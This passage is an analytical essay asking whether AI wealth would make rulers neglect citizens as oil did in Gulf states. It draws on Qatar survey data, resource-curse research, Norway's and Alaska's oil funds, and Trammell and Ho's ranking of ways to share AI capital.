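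But governments often leave problems unsolved even when they are cheap to fix. The United States expanded its child tax credit in 2021 and cut child poverty by nearly half. Congress let the expansion lapse, and child poverty rose sharply the following year. Goodwill also varies from one ruler to the next. Sultan Said and his son faced the same rebellion, but only the son responded by building schools. A good outcome is easier to reach if generosity costs rulers little, but citizens would still depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

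A law could oblige rulers to pay their citizens even if they didn't want to, provided that someone could enforce it. *Position* urges governments to pass a token tax now, before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. This timing makes sense because people have more power to demand such a law while the state still needs their work. But a tax only raises money, so citizens would also need a right to a share of it, and courts or voters strong enough to defend that right against a government that controlled the police and the army.

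### Where AI differs from oil

Many of the countries likely to collect AI income already have voters and welfare states, which the Gulf monarchies did not have when they found oil. An elected government that abolished pensions might face a 90% chance of losing the next election, and AI policing would not reduce that risk unless the government also rigged or cancelled the vote.

Oil states offer some evidence that established democracies can cope with resource wealth. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already fairly democratic avoided this decline. Norway has put its oil income into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

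However, those democracies still needed their people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Most of Norway's state revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and labour-replacing AI would threaten much of that other revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states' reliance on taxing their citizens has been one of the main forces behind democracy, and that AI could weaken that reliance. If they are right, Norway's experience with oil is a poor guide to what would happen after full automation. Votes would give rulers a strong reason to pay their citizens, but only while elections could still remove those rulers.

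Unlike AI, oil also runs out. Drago and Laine count this against AI, because they connect Saudi Arabia's push to diversify with its attempts to reform its treatment of women. But an oil state has to worry about paying pensions after the oil is gone, whereas a state with lasting AI income could promise them indefinitely.

That income may not last, though, because competition between AI companies could erase it. Unlike an oil field, which stays valuable while its owner does nothing, a model loses value as others catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate, based on the cost of getting a correct answer, of a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and about a threefold fall on another.

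A company can still earn a lot, but only if it stays ahead of its competitors. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Staying ahead is also expensive, and however large a company's revenue, the part it has to spend on computing is not rent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

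Some of the income from AI may go as rent to the owners of scarce inputs rather than to AI companies. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so chipmakers can charge more than their chips cost to produce. If AI models became cheap and interchangeable, the lasting rents might go to whoever owned the chip factories, power stations and land. A government could tax those owners instead, but only if they were within its jurisdiction.

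Falling AI prices therefore both support and weaken the Gulf objection. They could make services such as tutoring and medical advice so cheap that even a reluctant ruler would provide them. But they could also leave the ruler with much less money to share, and people would still need housing, food and energy, whose prices may not fall as fast as the price of AI.

### Who would be paid?

Gulf rulers are generous to citizens but not to the migrants who do most of the work, partly because they have less to fear from migrants. They can deport any who cause trouble, so they have less need to buy migrants' loyalty.

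When Barnett and colleagues compare AI systems to Qatar's migrant workers, they leave out what would happen to the migrants. If robots did their jobs, the migrants would lose their wages without gaining a right to benefits, and their families abroad would lose the money they send home. Qatar could still be just as generous to its citizens.

The same could happen to whole countries. Greenspun's proposal to nationalise the 20 most successful AI companies might support Americans, but it would offer nothing to a Kenyan clerk whose employer had replaced her with those companies' products. Oil-importing countries have always had their own workers to tax, but a country that imported labour-replacing AI could lose that revenue and have no AI companies to tax instead. Its ruler might fear revolt and still be unable to pay citizens. Eibl and Hertog's results are discouraging because threats from mass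 movements brought no overall improvement in schooling or health in oil-poor states.

Foreign governments would have little reason to fill the gap, because people outside their borders can't vote them out and would find it hard to overthrow them. Cheap open models might help more. A poor country that could run capable AI on ordinary hardware would keep more of the gains at home, though lower prices would also reduce the rents available to citizens of richer states.

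## Are well-paid but dependent citizens disempowered?

Drago and Laine would object even if a ruler enriched by AI paid every citizen a generous income. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that people should worry about the long-run stability of "any arrangement where you have no power", and that escaping the curse may open up far more fulfilling futures.

This reply contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the payments are insecure, because a ruler who doesn't need his people can stop paying them. The second is that even people who lived well on secure payments would have little say in how their society worked or who ran it.

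### Can citizens count on the money?

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that citizens of states like Oman are insecure because regimes that buy off their people after a threat of revolt "could always revert back to repression". The threatened oil states in Eibl and Hertog's study increased both welfare and repression rather than choosing between them, so citizens have to fear that the welfare will end while the repression continues. Oman kept its schools and clinics for decades after the rebellion, but Omanis never lost the means to rebel again.

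Gulf rulers took back some benefits after the oil price crashed in 2014. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (Gengler, Shockley and Ewers, 2019) reports that most Gulf states cut energy subsidies, which made fuel, water and electricity more expensive. Governments also introduced fees for public services and taxes on cigarettes, alcohol and junk food, and they could no longer offer every citizen a well-paid state job. A 20-year-old Saudi who worked at McDonald's told *The New York Times* that the older generation had gone straight from university into government work.

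These cuts fell far short of a return to neglect. Bahrain put off reducing food subsidies while it worked out how to compensate poorer citizens, and in 2017 Saudi Arabia began redirecting cash benefits to people on low incomes. The cuts also followed a collapse in revenue, which a state with growing AI income might never face. But fear of discontent still gave rulers a reason to be careful, and AI surveillance and weapons could remove that fear.

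Gengler and colleagues also wanted to know which benefits citizens would least like to lose. They studied Qatar, where oil and gas exports earned more than $175,000 per citizen in 2018. When interviewers asked Qataris to rate benefits from 0 to 10, everything except freedom from tax averaged between 8.4 and 9.7, which says little about priorities. So the researchers forced a choice. In a 2016 telephone survey of 812 citizens, interviewers described two packages, each containing two randomly drawn benefits, and asked which one the respondent would rather keep if the state had to save money. Each person chose three times. The results show how much each benefit raised or lowered a package's chances:

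| Benefit in the package | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Free education | +13 percentage points |
| Free health care | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government job opportunities | +4 (weakly significant) |
| Land grant | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

Qataris preferred services that go to every citizen over benefits that depend on an application, an official's approval or good connections. Gengler and colleagues attribute this to inequality, arguing that people hold on to what they are sure of receiving because they know the state shares its money unevenly. In a follow-up survey in 2017, 30% chose a new tax on goods and services as the most acceptable way to close the budget deficit. Another 27% rejected every option. Among people aged 27 to 50, those with lower incomes were more likely to reject them all.

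This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI wealth will pay for universal benefits, since people would most resent losing those. But the surveys didn't measure whether citizens can get what they want. Free utilities came third in the experiment, and most Gulf governments cut energy subsidies anyway. A parallel experiment on public spending found that people were 24 points less likely to choose a package that included involvement in regional crises, and 10 points less likely to choose one that included international investment. After Saudi Arabia and the Emirates began blockading Qatar in 2017, Qatar's state investment fund announced $45 billion of investments in the United States. The investments may have been sound, and their returns may even pay for future benefits, but Qatar's rulers chose them without popular oversight.

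### Could everyone live like a pensioner?

Rich democracies offer a better precedent. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to groups whose labour it does not value highly, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They see no law of nature preventing these transfers from continuing indefinitely. Their model is how rich people keep one another paying tax. If one cheats, the others' taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay, and the others keep contributing because they would face the same punishment if they stopped. Such an arrangement can last even if no taxpayer needs the recipients' work.

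Drago had already answered a version of this argument in a September 2025 interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which also appeared on The Cognitive Revolution as *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*. The host, Gus Docker, asked why governments could not extend the protection that pensioners enjoy to everyone. Drago replied that pensioners have worked for 40 years and paid into the system. He added that American retirees are much better off than before the New Deal of the 1930s, which involved mass unrest and workers using their bargaining power. He thinks a person's economic value is an important part of their political value, and he fears a world in which everyone is a pensioner for life, has nothing to bargain with, and lives on terms that each new government can change.

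Past work can't fully explain why rich countries support people who don't work, because those countries also support people who have been disabled since birth and have never paid in. Votes explain more. Elderly and disabled people can vote, and they live among workers who have ageing parents, expect to grow old and can go on strike. Full automation would end the workers' power to strike, but it would also make recipients of transfers nearly the whole electorate, so elections would be their main protection. The comparison with pensioners therefore holds as long as elections are free and the winners can make the owners of AI pay.

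It is harder to say whether elections would stay free. The pessimistic argument, which Trammell and Ho set out but call perhaps "too fatalistic", is that democracy may eventually disappear if industry no longer needs workers. Industry made it worthwhile to educate workers and bring them together in cities, which also made it easier for them to organise and to strike if elites refused them political representation.

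The Gulf doesn't fit Drago's link between economic and political value very well. In the interview, he said that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates provide a high quality of life for people who are economically important to the state, and that they rely on an underclass. But the underclass does most of the work. Gulf citizens get the benefits because they are citizens, and many hold jobs with little to do. Legal status can evidently protect people whose labour hardly matters, at least while their rulers have some reason to respect that status.

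### Does oil income weaken democracy?

If dependent people need votes to protect them, it matters whether governments become less democratic when their income does not come from their citizens. Most of the evidence concerns oil. *The sociology of the Gulf rentier systems* (Hertog, 2010) lists Michael Ross's landmark 2001 study among the works arguing that rents make a country less democratic. The usual reasoning is that a government that doesn't need to tax people can ignore them, and can use its oil money to buy off some opponents and coerce the rest. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that countries that were already fairly democratic escaped this decline in democracy, which suggests that it happens mainly where democracy was already weak.

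*Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) describes substantial evidence that no general political curse exists. Scholars have used the term for different claims: that oil makes countries less democratic, that it helps existing autocracies last longer, or that it makes regimes more stable in general. Only the first would mean that citizens lose power they used to have.

Early researchers also measured oil wealth badly, and Smith and Waldner find that very few current studies deal credibly with endogeneity, the possibility that the supposed effect influences the supposed cause or that something else drives both. For example, an autocrat whose other industries are failing may pump more oil. Oil and autocracy would then be correlated even if oil did not cause autocracy.

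Oil producers have followed very different political paths. Since the early 1980s, those in Latin America have become democratic, those in the Middle East have stayed firmly autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have been mixed. Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies at the end of the twentieth century. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Smith and Waldner conclude that if there is a political resource curse, it is overwhelmingly a problem of the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere, oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

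Smith and Waldner suspect that even in the Gulf, the political curse of oil is an illusion caused by survivorship bias, which arises when researchers can study only the cases that lasted. If small monarchies without oil tended to be absorbed by larger neighbours, a list of today's countries would include Qatar but not the poor emirates it should be compared with, which might have been just as autocratic. When they correct for this bias, they find no evidence of a political curse.

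Other researchers share some of these doubts. In *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz say the field is perhaps further from consensus than it was a decade earlier. They cite a 2011 study by Haber and Menaldo, who found no clear association between oil and democracy when they looked at changes within each country over time.

These doubts weaken the case that AI rents would destroy democracy, but they do not make the Gulf a reassuring model. The countries that best illustrate generous welfare are also those where oil and autocracy most reliably go together. And if oil did not make them autocratic, their citizens never had much power to trade for comfort. People in today's democracies do have power to lose, and we cannot learn from the Gulf what losing it would be like.

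### Comfort without agency

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine describe the outcome they want. People could still create economic value for themselves and disrupt existing elites, and everyone would have an unprecedentedly high standard of living. No company, government or small group would monopolise advanced AI, or power in general, and ordinary people would control their own destiny. A rich Gulf citizen has the high standard of living but not much of the rest.

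Money has not made Gulf citizens politically passive. Moritz's *Reformers and the Rentier State* (2018) uses 135 interviews with citizens of Qatar, Bahrain and Oman to study opposition since 2011, and disputes the assumption that payments rule out dissent. But people can object to a decision without being able to change it. Even Qatar's political openings have come largely from its rulers. BTI's *Country Report 2026 Qatar* (2026) credits Emir Hamad, who took power in 1995, with introducing a constitution and local elections and investing heavily in health care and education.

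People can lose their economic usefulness without losing this kind of control. A retired Norwegian may do no paid work but can still vote, join a party and take the government to court. A Qatari official with a secure salary and few duties may contribute as little to the economy, yet has far less say over who governs. If disempowerment means losing the ability to influence or resist the people who decide one's circumstances, only the official is disempowered. Drago and Laine want people to stay economically relevant because, they write in *The Intelligence Curse*, "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". Useful work is supposed to protect the Norwegian's rights, but it is uncertain whether those rights need such protection, and the same uncertainty surrounds the payments.

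This reply also concedes part of the objection. In an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine had written that with sufficiently strong AI the risk is not one of "insufficient material comfort", since governments could use AI wealth to fund a basic income. Laine's concern there was a static society, in which people find it harder to rise far above where they started and today's imbalances of power become permanent. This is a serious concern, but it differs from the forecast of poverty in *The Intelligence Curse*. Someone who answers the Gulf objection by pointing to lost agency is no longer arguing that AI wealth will make people poor, but that it will leave them powerless even if they receive pensions like Qatar's.

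People will disagree about how bad this would be. Someone with a dull job and little influence today might gladly accept early retirement with benefits as generous as Qatar's. The offer is less attractive if it also binds their grandchildren, who could not reject or renegotiate it.

### Control over the capital

How much power people lose depends partly on how they are paid. Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it, from least to most:

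| Form of payment | How it works | What citizens control |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The owners of robots agree among themselves to give money to everyone else | Nothing |
| Universal basic income | The government pays everyone cash | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns shares and passes on the returns | Their votes for politicians who also act as a shareholder |
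| Universal basic capital | Each person owns shares or other assets | Their own shareholder votes and dividends |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Each person can also direct, shut down or even destroy some equipment | Part of the machinery itself |

The order is only rough. A democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively might influence companies more than millions of small shareholders could. But shares have one clear advantage over taxes, because shareholders can still receive dividends from a company that moves abroad to avoid a tax.

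Gulf welfare would come near the top of this table, among the forms that give the least control. A basic income gives people some control only because they can vote for the government that pays it. Gulf citizens cannot vote out a ruling family, so their benefits are closer to philanthropy, though more reliable because the rulers fear unrest.

Norway's oil fund belongs to the state, which uses it to pay for public services. Norwegians have no personal share in the fund, but they control the government that owns it. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Steinar Holden, an economist who advised Norway's finance ministry. Holden is unsure how far other countries could copy this arrangement. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that scrutinised the system. Another country could set up a similar fund within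 a few years, but building the institutions that keep politicians from misusing it would take longer.

Alaska gives its people a more personal stake in its oil wealth. *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026), a working paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to create a permanent fund, after the state had quickly spent its first oil money. At least a quarter of mineral revenues goes into the fund, and the government cannot spend the principal. Since 1982 every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend from the returns ($1,312 per person in 2023). Alaskans call the dividend the "third rail" of their politics because interfering with it can end a politician's career. Kaznacheev argues that it also leads ordinary residents to monitor how the state manages the money.

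The watchdogs have not protected the dividend. Under a rule introduced in 2018, about 5% of the fund's average value goes into the state budget each year, and the legislature decides how much of that to pay out as dividends. In 2025 the dividend fell to around $1,000, its lowest ever after inflation. Kaznacheev links this to the long decline in oil production, but the fund holds over $80 billion. Five per cent of that is about $4 billion, or more than $5,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, so most of the money went to the government rather than directly to individuals. Residents also benefit from public spending, and they pay no state income tax. Still, the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and lawmakers in a working democracy were able to keep the larger share.

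Personal shares would be harder to trim this way, because no legislature would set the dividend each year. Drago's own account of history supports giving people property, since it includes a group whose bargaining power came from property rather than labour. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he traced British democracy to lords who could bargain with the king because of the material possessions they controlled.

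A government could also give people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why this might not be enough. People used to living on wages and trusting the state might save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect everyone from a few very rich people with armies of drones, so each person who sells their shares makes others slightly less safe. This is an argument for restricting sales, though people would then own property they are not free to sell.

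Shares also depend on the law for protection, and a government that could nationalise AI companies, as Greenspun suggests, could also take its citizens' shares in them. Kill switches are the only item in the ranking that would not rely on a court. Citizens could use them to stop the machines, much as workers stop work in a strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and would be immensely risky if done badly, since a switch could let one angry person shut down equipment that many others depend on.
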